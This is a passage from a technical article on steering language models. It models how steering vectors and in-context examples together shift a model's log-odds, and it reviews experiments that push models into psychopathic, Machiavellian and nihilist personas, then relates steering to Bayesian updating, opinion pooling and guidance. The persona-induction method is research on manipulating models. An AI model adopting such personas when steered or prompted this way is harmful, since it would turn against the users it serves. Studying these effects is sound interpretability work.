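| 16 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

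The crossover is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With these values, the number of examples needed falls from 16 to 9 to 4 as the strength rises from 0 to 1 to 2, and steering at −1 raises it to 25. The first unit of strength replaces seven examples and the second replaces only five, because later examples have less effect than earlier ones. The formula also predicts abrupt changes. At nine examples, raising the strength from 0 to 2 takes the model from usually not adopting the persona to usually adopting it, while the same change with no examples raises the probability of adopting it by only 10 percentage points.

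### What the persona experiments found

The main experiments used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Before each yes/no question, Bigelow and colleagues inserted earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character. They tested 25 different numbers of exchanges, from 0 to 128, each at 33 steering strengths from −10 to +10, most of them between −1 and +1. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 randomly drawn prompts.

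They then fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each persona and language model. Each fit used the 29 strengths between −3 and +3, so four constants had to reproduce 725 averages. To test the equation, they left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and compared its predictions for the missing strengths with the model's actual answers.

| Model or task | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for the crossover $N^*$ |
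|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | |
| Traits that the model claims readily | 0.87 | |
| Sentiment with swapped labels | 0.96 | |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama adopted the personas after only a few examples, much sooner than the small models, but the same equation fitted it. The weakest result came from the readily claimed traits, such as an interest in science and a desire to create allies. Belief in these traits sometimes rose more steeply or levelled off earlier than the equation allows. In the sentiment task, a model labels financial news sentences as positive, neutral or negative after examples in which the labels have swapped meanings. This task needed considerably more examples than the persona tasks.

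The narcissism persona responded less to small steering strengths than the other personas did, and the model needed more examples to adopt it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire carries a weaker signal for that trait, which would weaken the effect of both steering and examples. In the Gaussian case, a small $D^2$ would also weaken both, because $D^2$ sets both the evidence in a typical text and the size of the shift. In a side experiment, vectors built from prompts that already contained examples unexpectedly had less effect than vectors of the same length built from a single question. Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for this.

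The additive rule held over a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability followed the predicted S-shaped curve for strengths between −3 and +3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and +1.5 on the two nihilist personas. At much larger strengths, the probability drifted towards 50%.

It also held only at certain layers and in certain models. Before the main runs, Bigelow and colleagues tried every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and +1. The effect stood out at layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 in Qwen and layer 20 in Gemma, while steering at most other layers had no clear effect. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering did not clearly affect behaviour at any layer. Such a model may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or the vector may have been a bad one. The correlations in the table therefore come from layers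 that the researchers picked because steering worked there.

Averaging over prompts could also produce a smooth S-shaped curve. If each prompt flipped abruptly from "No" to "Yes" at a different threshold, the average over 100 prompts could still look like this, although no single prompt had received a fixed number of nats. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than raw data, and *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that the effect of steering varies a great deal between inputs.

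A correlation of 0.98 also does not show that the model is calibrated. Predictions can correlate perfectly with actual values and still be wrong, as when the predictions are 30%, 50% and 70% and the actual values are 10%, 50% and 90%. The correlation here is also between a fitted equation's predictions and the language model's own probabilities. The experiment cannot check those probabilities against the truth, because no fact about the world determines whether the assistant is a psychopath.

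The experiments support the claim that, on average and within the working range, steering strength $m$ and the number of examples $N$ have additive effects on the log-odds. The effects are close enough to additive that an equation fitted at some strengths predicts the crossover at others. A stricter test would add an interaction term between $m$ and $N$ to the equation and check whether the predictions improve.

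### Whether models treat a prompt as evidence

The equation treats examples as evidence and steering as adding to that evidence. The comparison is informative only if language models respond to ordinary evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule.

The theoretical support for treating a prompt as Bayesian evidence is narrow. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains that an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes can learn in context through implicit Bayesian inference, and that small transformers come close to exact Bayesian answers on controlled tasks. Neither result shows that a general-purpose model updates this way on an arbitrary natural-language prompt.

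*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether general-purpose models update as Bayes' rule requires, given their own probabilities. One item concerns a person's favourite author. The observed update is the change in the model's log-odds of Jane Austen relative to Shakespeare when the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" is added earlier in the text. The update that Bayes' rule requires is the log-likelihood ratio, calculated separately from the probability the model assigns to that sentence after each author's name.

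Over 6,460 such comparisons, the observed and required updates correlated at between 0.48 and 0.74 in the ten models that Imran and colleagues tabulate, and larger models did better. But the observed updates were too small, with a slope against the required updates of between 0.30 and 0.48, where perfect updating would give 1. A sentence that should have moved the log-odds by 3 nats, according to the model's own probabilities, moved them by only 0.9 to 1.4.

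The cause isn't clear. Imran and colleagues found a lower slope when the evidence was improbable text, which suggests that the choice of sentences contributes. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. The study covered only models without chat training, up to about 15 billion parameters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same measure to models playing games and found that their updates became smaller and less Bayesian as the interaction went on. This is consistent with an exponent that discounts later examples. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did.

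Models also fail a test of consistency over time. If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions they expect to make after one more observation. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models violate this requirement, called the martingale property, even on simple artificial data such as coin tosses.

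Researchers can also use coin tosses to measure how firmly a model holds a belief. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of tosses, asked for a prediction, then added new tosses and asked again. They used the size of the change to calculate how many new tosses the old belief counted as. For an ideal Bayesian, a record of 64 tosses counts as 64, and so does a sentence giving only the number of heads and tails in that record. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the record counted as 20 to 53 tosses and the sentence as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

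The layout of the text also affected how much the models updated. When 16 new tosses appeared on a separate line after a record of 64, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models updated about two to four times as much as a Bayesian would. When the new tosses were on the record's line, these models updated less than a Bayesian would, and Llama did not update at all. Li and colleagues conclude that models do not keep a count of the evidence behind a belief but re-estimate it from the text each time they answer.

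Written reasoning largely removes the problem. When three of the Qwen models wrote out the counts before answering, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same contrast on a harder task, identifying an invented protein from a series of experiments with known error rates. Without reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from the exact posterior, and their final success rates were at least 30% lower than those of a Bayesian program. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to it. When the calculation required simulation, reasoning alone failed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded once it could run code.

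Filbry and colleagues also asked the models for sets of related probabilities in separate chats. In most cases the answers contradicted one another badly enough that a bookmaker could have used them to set bets that made money whatever happened. Such contradictions were rare within a single chat for the two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B.

These successes depend on models doing the arithmetic in text. The persona experiments measured the probability of "Yes" or "No" immediately after the question, so they should be compared with the results without reasoning. In those results, evidence from the prompt moves beliefs in the right direction but by unreliable amounts. One nat of steering, as estimated from answers, shifts the log-odds by one nat, while one nat of text evidence, as estimated from the model's likelihoods, may shift them by less than half as much.

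One result connects evidence from text with addition in activation space. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after a round of user feedback. A linear probe on the difference predicted how far an ideal Bayesian assistant's beliefs had moved, with a correlation of up to 0.59. So part of the update could be read from a vector, although that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation.

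### A changed prior or a new piece of evidence

Bigelow and colleagues describe examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior. In the plain-language summary of the conference version, Bigelow and colleagues write of a nudge to the model's prior tendency. The alternative is to call steering evidence, as a log-likelihood ratio that someone adds by hand. For a constant shift of $s$ nats, the two descriptions differ only in where the brackets go:

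$$\Big(\ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+s\Big)+\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}=\ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\Big(\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}+s\Big)$$

If the prior is −4 nats, the prompt adds 2 nats of evidence and steering adds 1 nat, the final log-odds are −1 whether we count the steering as part of the prior or as evidence. We therefore can't tell which it is by measuring the final log-odds, which is what the 725 averages measure.

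The shift can be described as a change in the prior or as new evidence, because the arithmetic is the same. The argument for "prior" is that the shift does not depend on the prompt, but a separate observation can have this property too. Suppose a friend of the critic mentions that the critic enjoyed the film. If the remark is independent of what the review contains, it adds the same number of nats to the log-odds for every review. The choice between the two words matters only for questions about something other than the size of a single shift.

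Evidence adds less when it repeats what the prompt already shows, but a changed prior adds the same amount regardless. After 128 answers in the character of a psychopath, being told that the speaker is a psychopath should therefore add very little. The belief-dynamics equation uses the same $a$ for every prompt length and still fits well, which favours the prior. This support is weak, though, because after many examples the probabilities are close to 100%, where losing a nat or two of log odds would barely change them.

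A sharper test is whether the vector's effect grows as the text gets longer. Researchers usually add the vector at every token. If each addition acted as a new, independent observation, the shift in log odds would grow with each token. If the vector acted as a changed prior or a single observation, the shift would stay constant. Li and colleagues tested this on coin tosses, using a vector made by subtracting the average activation on records with 25% heads from the average on records with 75% heads. As new tosses arrived, the shift stayed constant in Llama 3.1 8B but grew in Qwen3.8-27B.

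In the smaller Qwen3-8B, the same vector did not change the current prediction. It shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 nats, but only after new tosses arrived, which the additive rule does not predict. The model's sensitivity to those tosses also fell from 0.67 to 0.10, about a seventh of its original value. Some loss is normal, because the curve of probability against evidence flattens away from 50%, but a shift of 2.3 nats from a starting point of 50% would cut the slope only to about a third. The vector seems to have both added to the evidence and weakened its effect.

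Even the constant shift in Llama does not quite match a prior or evidence. For a yes/no concept such as a persona, Bayes' rule says that a prior and an observation each shift the log odds by an amount that stays the same as more evidence arrives. But when estimating how often a coin lands heads, the influence of the prior and of old tosses shrinks as new tosses come in, so an offset that never shrinks is closer to a standing bias in the answers.

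Li and colleagues also added the vector only once, at the last few tokens of a record of 16 tosses. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, this changed the prediction about as much as a different record would. They then appended 16 new tosses and measured how much of the difference remained. An ideal Bayesian with a uniform prior would keep 53% of it. Llama 3.1 8B kept 42% and Qwen3-8B 43% when the difference came from real records, but at most 12% and 24% when it came from the vector. Appending a passage of similar length about a town library instead left the vector's effect in place, so the new tosses, not the extra text, removed most of the effect.

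This fits the idea that models re-read their prompts, because a vector adds no tosses to the prompt for the model to re-read. In these models, a single addition changes the answer without the support that a prior or real evidence would have. Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, kept 34–61% of the vector's effect, compared with 29% for real records. This may be because most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back over the text, but Li and colleagues could test only one model of this type.

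They also tried to add confidence directly, using the difference between records of 64 tosses and records of 8. Adding it to a short record left the belief as easy to overturn as before. In Llama, the short record was worth 3 to 5 tosses at every dose, compared with 17 for the long one.

Edits to activations can sometimes work more like real beliefs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to keep track of a changing state in written notes, then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the notes. The models applied the next operation to the altered state, and their answers changed correctly when the operation changed. But those models had learned to use exactly that representation, and the paper warns that other edits may change behaviour without working this way.

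The remaining difference between a prior and evidence is what would justify the shift. Evidence has to come from knowledge of a particular case, whereas a prior describes the whole population of cases and should change if the base rate has changed. Suppose 5% of the magazine's reviews used to be favourable, but under a kinder editor 51% are, while pleased and displeased critics write just as they did before. A model that still assumes the old rate will underestimate the log odds that each review is favourable by 3 nats, and a steering vector that adds 3 nats to all of them makes exactly the correction Bayes' rule prescribes.

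## Steering as log-linear pooling of distributions

At the model's last layer, we can calculate exactly how adding a vector changes the probability of every candidate word. Statisticians use the resulting formula to merge several experts' forecasts, so what they know about merging forecasts also applies to steering.

### What addition does at the last layer

Suppose a model is continuing a film review, and a researcher has two other reviews at hand, one favourable and one unfavourable. Let $f$, $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the final activations on the three texts, and $P$, $P_1$ and $P_0$ the model's distributions over the next word. The softmax makes $P(y)$ proportional to $e^{f\cdot g(y)}$, where $g(y)$ is the output matrix's row for the word $y$. Adding $m(f_1-f_0)$ to $f$ therefore gives

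$$P_m(y)\;\propto\; e^{(f+m(f_1-f_0))\cdot g(y)}\;\propto\; P(y)\left(\frac{P_1(y)}{P_0(y)}\right)^{m}$$

Each softmax denominator is the same for every word, so the denominators cancel when we rescale the new probabilities to sum to 1. Here is an example with only three possible words.

| Next word | $P$ | $P_1$ | $P_0$ | $P_1/P_0$ | Steered, $m=1$ | Steered, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
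| "dull" | 60% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 26% | 7% |
| "superb" | 30% | 60% | 30% | 2 | 64% | 86% |
| "long" | 10% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 11% | 7% |

For "superb" at strength 1, we multiply 0.3 by 2 to get 0.6, then divide by the total for all three words, 0.94. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of "superb" over "dull" by 5, which adds 1.61 nats to the log odds. The vector doesn't change the logit of "long", but the word's probability still rises a little and then falls as strength increases, because the total for the other two words changes.

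A difference-of-means vector uses many texts on each side, and the same algebra covers it. If $\bar f$ is the average of $N$ final activations, then

$$e^{\bar f\cdot g(y)}\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}P_i(y)^{1/N}$$

So the average activation corresponds to the geometric mean of the $N$ distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. The steered distribution is then a product of the prompt's distribution, raised to the power 1, and the reviews' distributions, each raised to the power $m/N$ if the review is favourable and $-m/M$ if it is unfavourable. With 50 reviews of each kind and a strength of $m = 1$, these exponents are 0.02 and −0.02.

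The identity is exact only if the researcher adds the vector after the model's final rescaling. Many models, including Llama, divide the last activation by its root-mean-square size, and a vector added before that step changes the size. If the vector is as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, adding it at strength 1 makes the sum 1.41 times as long as the original activation, so the rescaling cuts the exponents on both the prompt's and the vector's contributions from 1 to 0.71. At strength 3, the exponent is 0.32 for the prompt and 0.95 for the vector. As the strength grows further, the prompt's exponent approaches 0 and the vector's approaches 1.

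A vector added in a middle layer changes the final activation, which multiplies each word's probability by some factor. Any intervention does this, so the pooling formula is informative only if the factor is the same on every prompt. The softmax guarantees this when the vector is added at the last layer, but there is no such guarantee for earlier layers. Where activations encode log-posteriors, the formula also holds for hidden concepts, with $p(z\mid x)$ in place of $P(y)$.

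### Merging the forecasts of several experts

Log-linear pooling combines distributions $P_1,\dots,P_n$ by raising each to a weight and multiplying:

$$P_{\text{pool}}(y)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(y)^{w_i}$$

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed this rule and its alternatives as ways to combine the opinions of human experts. Engineers now use these rules for tasks such as merging sensor readings. The survey *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham et al., 2022) stresses that no single rule is best for every purpose.

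For a yes/no question, the pooled log-odds are the weighted sum of the experts' log-odds. So if the experts started from a common prior and their weights sum to one, pooling averages their evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the result as the posterior of a hypothetical expert whose evidence had the average strength.

The main theoretical argument for log-linear pooling is that, when the weights are non-negative and sum to one, experts can update on shared evidence before or after pooling and get the same result, provided they agree on how probable the evidence was under each outcome. Pooling rules with this property are called externally Bayesian. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, log-linear pooling with such weights is the only externally Bayesian rule. *Characterization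 of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the externally Bayesian rules. Dietrich and List (2014) note in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that some of these rules let the weights depend on the opinions, and they find the extra conditions that exclude such rules technical and not very compelling.

That log-linear pooling has the property takes one line to show. If the news has likelihood $L(y)$ under each outcome, updating first gives

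$$\prod_i\big(P_i(y)\,L(y)\big)^{w_i}=L(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}$$

so the news counts exactly once if the weights sum to one. Negative weights do no harm here, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) states the result for arbitrary real weights. The steering formula has weights of $1$, $m$ and $-m$, which sum to one at every strength.

Suppose a smudge on the page is twice as likely to look the way it does if the next word is "superb" than if it is either of the other two words. In the three-word example at strength 1, "superb" gets a probability of 78% whether we update all three distributions on the smudge before steering or update only the steered distribution afterwards. The plain average of $P$ and $P_1$ instead gives 61% if we update first and 62% if we average first.

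A researcher builds the vector once, so new text changes only the prompt's own distribution. Updating on that text before or after pooling still gives the same result, because the prompt has a weight of exactly 1. Dietrich and List call this property individualwise Bayesianity. It requires the result to be the same whether one expert learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Steering lacks this property for the texts behind the vector. Any evidence in the favourable reviews enters with an exponent of $m$, so it counts twice at strength 2.

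Real models don't always follow the rule, even for the prompt. When Li and colleagues added a vector only at the end of a record of coin tosses, the vector lost most of its effect in two of their models after new tosses, so order mattered in those models.

### Vetoes and negative weights

If one expert gives an outcome zero probability, a log-linear pool does too, whatever probabilities the other experts give it. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues list this as a known limitation of the method in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (2023). If one expert rules an outcome out and another is certain of it, the pool is undefined. Allard, Comunian and Renard suggest keeping every probability between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid this in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (2012).

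A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so one model can't completely rule out an outcome, but a near-zero probability can still lower the pooled probability a lot. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who puts an outcome at 0.1% and another who puts it at 50%. With equal weights, the log-linear pool is about 3%, compared with 25% for a plain average.

Averaging over many texts weakens any single text's veto. Suppose 49 of 50 favourable reviews give a word a probability of 10% and the last one gives it one in a million. That one review lowers the geometric mean of the word's probabilities by 21% before rescaling, but lowers the ordinary mean by only 2%. A few odd texts can therefore have a disproportionate effect on a steering vector, particularly for words that are likely given the other texts.

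The negative weight on $P_0$ has the opposite effect and can greatly raise the probability of a word that is very unlikely on the unfavourable reviews, because the ratio divides by that small probability. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1% on the prompt, 1% on the favourable reviews and 0.01% on the unfavourable ones, and the ratio is about 1 for all other words. Steering raises the word's probability to 9% at strength 1 and to 91% at strength 2, although it was at most 1% on the prompt and on both sets of reviews.

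Negative weights also allow the pool to rank two outcomes differently from every expert. With non-negative weights, if every expert gives one outcome a higher probability than another, so does the pool. Carvalho and colleagues cite a proof that, with at least three outcomes and under mild conditions, log-linear pooling is the only rule that preserves the experts' relative judgments in this way. Steering does not always preserve them. In the three-word example, none of the three distributions ranks "long" above "dull", but the steered distribution does at strength 2, by 7.2% to 6.9%. Steering can also produce a probability outside the range of the original ones. "Superb" reaches 64% at strength 1, although the highest probability in any of the three distributions is 60%.

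### When the result should be more extreme than its inputs

Going outside that range is sometimes correct. Suppose that, at the magazine where 5% of reviews are favourable, a review's opening and an independent remark by the critic's friend each provide 3 nats of evidence that the review is favourable. Either one alone raises the probability to 51%, and Bayes' rule gives 95% for both together. The pooling rules give different answers.

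| Rule | Weights on review, remark and prior | Probability that the review is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | ½, ½, 0 | 51% |
| Log-linear pool | ½, ½, 0 | 51% |
| Product | 1, 1, 0 | 53% |
| Product divided by the prior | 1, 1, −1 | 95% |

Both averages preserve unanimity, so if every expert assigns a probability of 51%, the pooled probability is also 51%. Dietrich and List argue that this is right when the experts have the same information but wrong when each has private information. If several climate experts start from a much lower prior and each reach 90% using different evidence, the group's probability should be above 90%.

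When each expert has private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the distributions, which machine-learning researchers call a product of experts. The plain product is correct if the experts share no background information, so that a uniform prior is reasonable. Here the prior was 5%, and the plain product counts it twice, once in each opinion. Dividing by the prior once corrects this. Allard and colleagues derive the general formula for $n$ sources that are independent given the outcome, in which the prior has weight $1-n$.

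With two sources, that is the steering formula at strength 1, with $P_0$ as the prior. If $b$ is the common prior in log-odds, and the prompt and the two sets of texts provide $e$, $e_1$ and $e_0$ nats of evidence, the steered log-odds are

$$(b+e)+m(b+e_1)-m(b+e_0)=b+e+m(e_1-e_0)$$

The prior counts once at every strength, because the weights sum to one. At strength 1, steering is exactly the Bayesian combination of the prompt with the favourable reviews if the evidence is independent of the prompt given the answer and the contrasting texts are neutral, so that $e_0$ is zero.

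If the contrasting texts show the opposite of the target, as "Hate" does for "Love", $e_0$ is negative and a strength of 1 adds too much. For example, if the target texts give 3 nats and the contrasting texts give −3, the difference is 6 nats, so the correct strength is one half. When the sources overlap, the correct weights are smaller by an amount that depends on the overlap.

### Straight lines and mixtures

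Linear pooling instead takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. This gives the same probabilities as picking one expert at random, with chances equal to the weights, and trusting that expert completely. Its appeal is that the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List report that with more than two outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that has this property and also preserves unanimity. They consider it defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way to use evidence. Allard and colleagues compare linear pooling to a logical OR and multiplication to an AND. In their simulations of two geological models, log-linear pooling predicted best and linear pooling worst.

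*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) finds the same contrast inside neural networks. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way in a straight line from one final activation to another gives a log-linear pool of the two distributions, with weights $1-t$ and $t$. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" 80%, "called" 19.9% and "Berlin" 0.1%, and another swaps the probabilities of the two cities. Halfway along the line, "called" has 78% and each city 11%, whereas an equal mixture would give "called" 20% and each city 40%. The cities lose probability in the pool because each is very unlikely under one of the prompts, but they stay likely in the mixture because each is very likely under the other.

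The effect also appears in image search. Park and colleagues took the midpoint between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images through a softmax. The midpoint gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption did.

To produce a mixture inside a model, they use a second set of coordinates. The dual coordinate of an activation is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the activation gives them:

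$$\phi(f)=\sum_y P(y)\,g(y)$$

Moving in a straight line between two dual coordinates corresponds to mixing the distributions, but in general only approximately. A softmax over 262,000 tokens with a few thousand dimensions cannot produce every mixture, so the result is the closest distribution the model can produce.

### Adding a probe's weights instead

Some researchers steer with a linear probe's weights instead of a difference of means. Park and colleagues argue that this is a type mismatch. An activation is a point in the model's space, whereas a probe's weights, like the token vectors $g(y)$, are a rule for turning such a point into a number.

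The effect of adding a probe's weights to the activations depends on the scale of the activations, even when that scale doesn't affect the model's outputs. If we double all the activations and halve the token vectors, the outputs stay the same, but the probe's weights must halve to give the same readings. Because the token vectors have halved too, adding the weights once changes the log-odds by only a quarter as much. If we stretch only some entries of the activations, the direction of the probe's weights relative to the activations changes as well. A difference-of-means vector doesn't have this problem because it is a difference between two points, so it doubles with the activations and steering with it works as before.

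Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which adds the probe's weights to the dual coordinate $\phi(f)$ instead of to $f$. They aim to change one concept without changing others. For example, after "He is my", changing the gender should move probability from "father" to "mother" without affecting the probability of "friend".

A fixed vector can't do this reliably. Suppose it raises the logit of "mother", lowers that of "father" by the same amount, and leaves that of "friend" unchanged.

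| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Fixed vector, until "father" and "mother" are level | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Fixed vector, until "mother" is 6 times as probable | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Bayes' rule for the gender, until they are level | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The fixed vector temporarily adds 8 percentage points to the probability of "friend". Evidence about only the person's gender would not do this if gender and relationship are independent. Because "friend" fits both genders, the evidence should multiply its probability by an average of the factors for each gender, weighted by the genders' prior probabilities. That average varies from prompt to prompt, so a single vector can't supply it. Even at the last layer, where adding a vector is an exact product of distributions over words, the result therefore need not be an exact Bayesian update about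 the concept behind those words.

Dual steering gives the last row of the table. Among all activations that give the probe a chosen reading, it finds the one whose output distribution is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average drop in log-probability, in nats, of outputs sampled from the original. If the distribution also splits into a part for the concept and a separate part for everything else, this activation changes the second part as little as possible. These results come from a theorem that assumes the probe gives the concept's exact probability at every activation.

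The method is harder to run than plain addition because dual coordinates can't leave the region that the token vectors span. If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, for example, no direction leads to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps in the ordinary coordinates. At each step they solve a system of equations based on how the token vectors vary under the current probabilities. They use only the 20,000 most probable tokens and add a small correction for cases where the desired direction is missing.

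They tested dual steering on the final layer of Gemma 3 4B, with contexts from 10,000 web texts and more than 300 word pairs, such as "maintain" and "maintains". The concepts included verb endings and English versus French. They steered until the target words had 99.99% of the pairs' combined probability, and measured how everything else changed along the way. In one text that ended "to build and", plain addition gave considerable probability to the unrelated word "to" before it reached "maintains", while dual steering moved the probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In MetaCLIP-2, steering the query "a photo of one cat" from "cat" towards "dog" by plain addition temporarily made an image with both animals the top result.

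Dual steering preserved the other probabilities better overall, but by how much depended on the vector. With a difference of means, plain addition kept the pairs' total probability fairly steady for several concepts, though it sometimes changed the ranking of the other words. The probes also didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because at the same probe reading, steered activations usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural ones did. The results are stronger evidence against adding probe weights than for replacing the difference of means, and they cover only the final layer, where researchers seldom steer.

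### Guidance on the output probabilities

One family of methods applies the pooling formula to the model's output directly, which avoids any doubt about layers. Classifier-free guidance began as a way to make image generators follow their prompts more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. They run the model twice for each new token, once with the prompt $c$ and once with a negative prompt $\bar c$, which may be empty, and combine the results:

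$$\hat P(y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid \bar c)\left(\frac{P(y\mid c)}{P(y\mid\bar c)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The weights are $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, which again sum to one. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary generation, and a larger $\gamma$ corresponds to a steering strength of $m=\gamma-1$, with the prompted model as both $P$ and $P_1$. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to how strongly the word $y$ suggests the prompt $c$, so guidance counts the prompt as evidence $\gamma$ times. Unlike steering with a fixed vector, guidance recalculates the ratio for every token from the text so far, which roughly doubles the computation.

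The formula is exact for each next token but not for whole texts. The program rescales the probabilities at every step by a total that depends on the tokens already written, so sampling one token at a time does not give the pooled distribution over complete texts. The same is true of steering at the last layer.

Moderate guidance often helped. At $\gamma=1.5$, it raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, from 73.6% to 81.3%. But nearly every model got slightly worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If a model already weighted its prompt correctly, counting the prompt one and a half times should make its probabilities worse. The gains may arise because models underreact to evidence, as Imran and colleagues found, but accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse.

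Strong guidance made results worse, and the strength at which this began depended on the task. Sanchez and colleagues tested two small code-writing models on 164 programming problems.

| Guidance weight $\gamma$ | 350M model, one attempt | 350M model, 100 attempts | 2B model, one attempt | 2B model, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.8% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 28.0% |
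| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% | 29.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 24.4% |

With 100 attempts, even mild guidance lowered the success rate. Guided models failed every attempt at many problems they occasionally solved without guidance, as one would expect if guidance narrows the range of answers. Separately, in a Falcon model, guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7.

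Sanchez and colleagues found that stronger guidance worked with the chatbot GPT4All. They told it, for example, to write a sad response, used its default instructions as the negative prompt, and collected 611 votes from 71 people. At $\gamma=3$, voters preferred the guided reply 75% of the time for following the instructions, and rated it about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided one, but relevance declined from $\gamma=4$. In diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over many steps, a higher guidance weight also makes the text follow the prompt more closely but vary less, according to *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Ordinary language models seldom use guidance when they generate text, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), which adapts the idea for training.

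*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a safeguard against words that have a tiny probability in the denominator. It excludes every token whose ordinary probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. If the top word has 50% and the fraction is one tenth, only words with at least 5% remain, so the word that steering raised from 0.1% to 91% in the earlier example would be excluded. The paper acknowledges that the cut-off departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance but reports that it works well in practice.

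## Overlapping evidence, double counting and extremizing

Suppose five forecasters start from even odds, and each ends up giving an event a probability of 70%. Their average, also 70%, is the right combined forecast if all five read the same report, but it is far too cautious if each has independent evidence. Moving from 50% to 70% takes 0.85 nats of evidence, and five independent pieces of that size add up to 4.24 nats, or a probability of 98.6%. In most real groups, the forecasters share some of their evidence but not all of it.

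Statisticians correct an average forecast that is too cautious by moving it further from its starting point, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1. They call this extremizing. The right factor depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Overlap is also a problem in steering, because a vector adds its nats of evidence even if the prompt, another vector or the text so far has already supplied the same evidence.

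### How overlap determines the factor

Suppose the event starts at even odds and each of $n$ forecasters sees one signal $s_i$. The signal is normal with variance 1, and its mean is $d/2$ if the event will happen and $-d/2$ if it won't. Forecaster $i$'s log-odds are then $L_i=d\,s_i$ nats. Given either outcome, any two signals have a correlation of $\rho$.

This is the Gaussian case from earlier, with signals in place of activations, so the combined log-odds are

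$$L=d\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}s$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $n$ ones, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has 1 on its diagonal and $\rho$ everywhere else. Every row of $\Sigma$ sums to $1+(n-1)\rho$, so multiplying $\mathbf{1}$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ just divides it by that number:

$$L=\frac{\sum_i L_i}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}\,\bar L$$

The fraction in front of the average $\bar L$ is the extremizing factor.

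| Correlation $\rho$ | Factor for 5 forecasters | An average of 70% becomes | Factor for 50 forecasters | An average of 70% becomes |
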